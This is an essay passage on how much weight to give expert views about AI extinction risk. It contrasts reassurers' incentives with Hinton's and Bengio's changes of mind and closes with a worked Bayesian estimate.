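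Gary Marcus has no AI model to sell, but his reputation rests largely on the argument that the companies exaggerate what their systems can do. Reassurance about extinction fits that argument well. It fits less well with his hostility to the companies, because a critic who only wanted to harm them could have warned of extinction too. Investors' interests are easier to identify. Kohout cites a manifesto by Marc Andreessen as an example of the view that delaying AI amounts to murder because of the lives it might have saved. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so he would profit if others accepted that view.

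LeCun, Marcus and Andreessen have all held their views for years, and none of them gives up anything obvious by offering reassurance. Their statements therefore deserve about as little weight as a warning from a lifelong pessimist. A reassurance comparable to Coxon's resignation would come from a safety researcher who gave up their career because they had found the danger to be small. That would be worth hearing, but the researcher might leave quietly, and newspapers probably wouldn't report it.

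### Two changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder to dismiss as lifelong pessimists, because both spent most of their careers unworried. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because language models could do things he had not expected, such as explain why a joke was funny. He also came to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn from different data and combine what they learn, whereas people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through language.

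Bengio, a professor in Montreal, publicly dismissed fears of dangerous AI in 2016. He later wrote that he had known the arguments for years without taking them seriously, and that ChatGPT forced him to reconsider in early 2023. He said reconsidering was difficult because he wanted to feel that his life's work was good for the world. He did not need inside knowledge to change his mind, since anyone could use ChatGPT.

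Both men moved towards a conclusion that made their own achievements look worse, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the change. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave his job. Both have gained an even larger audience, but neither needed one. They mainly learned that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. This is good evidence about timing, but it is evidence of danger only if they were right all along that machines smarter than people would be hard to control.

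LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio but did not become alarmed. Suppose each of the three had a 30% chance of becoming alarmed by 2023 if the danger was real and a 10% chance if it was not. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind then each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and LeCun's failure to change has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. If the three judged independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 0.78, or 7, which raises a 2% estimate of the danger to 12.5%. If Bengio simply followed Hinton, the combined ratio is 2.3, which raises the estimate only to 4.5%. The three have known one another for decades, so the right figure is probably in between.
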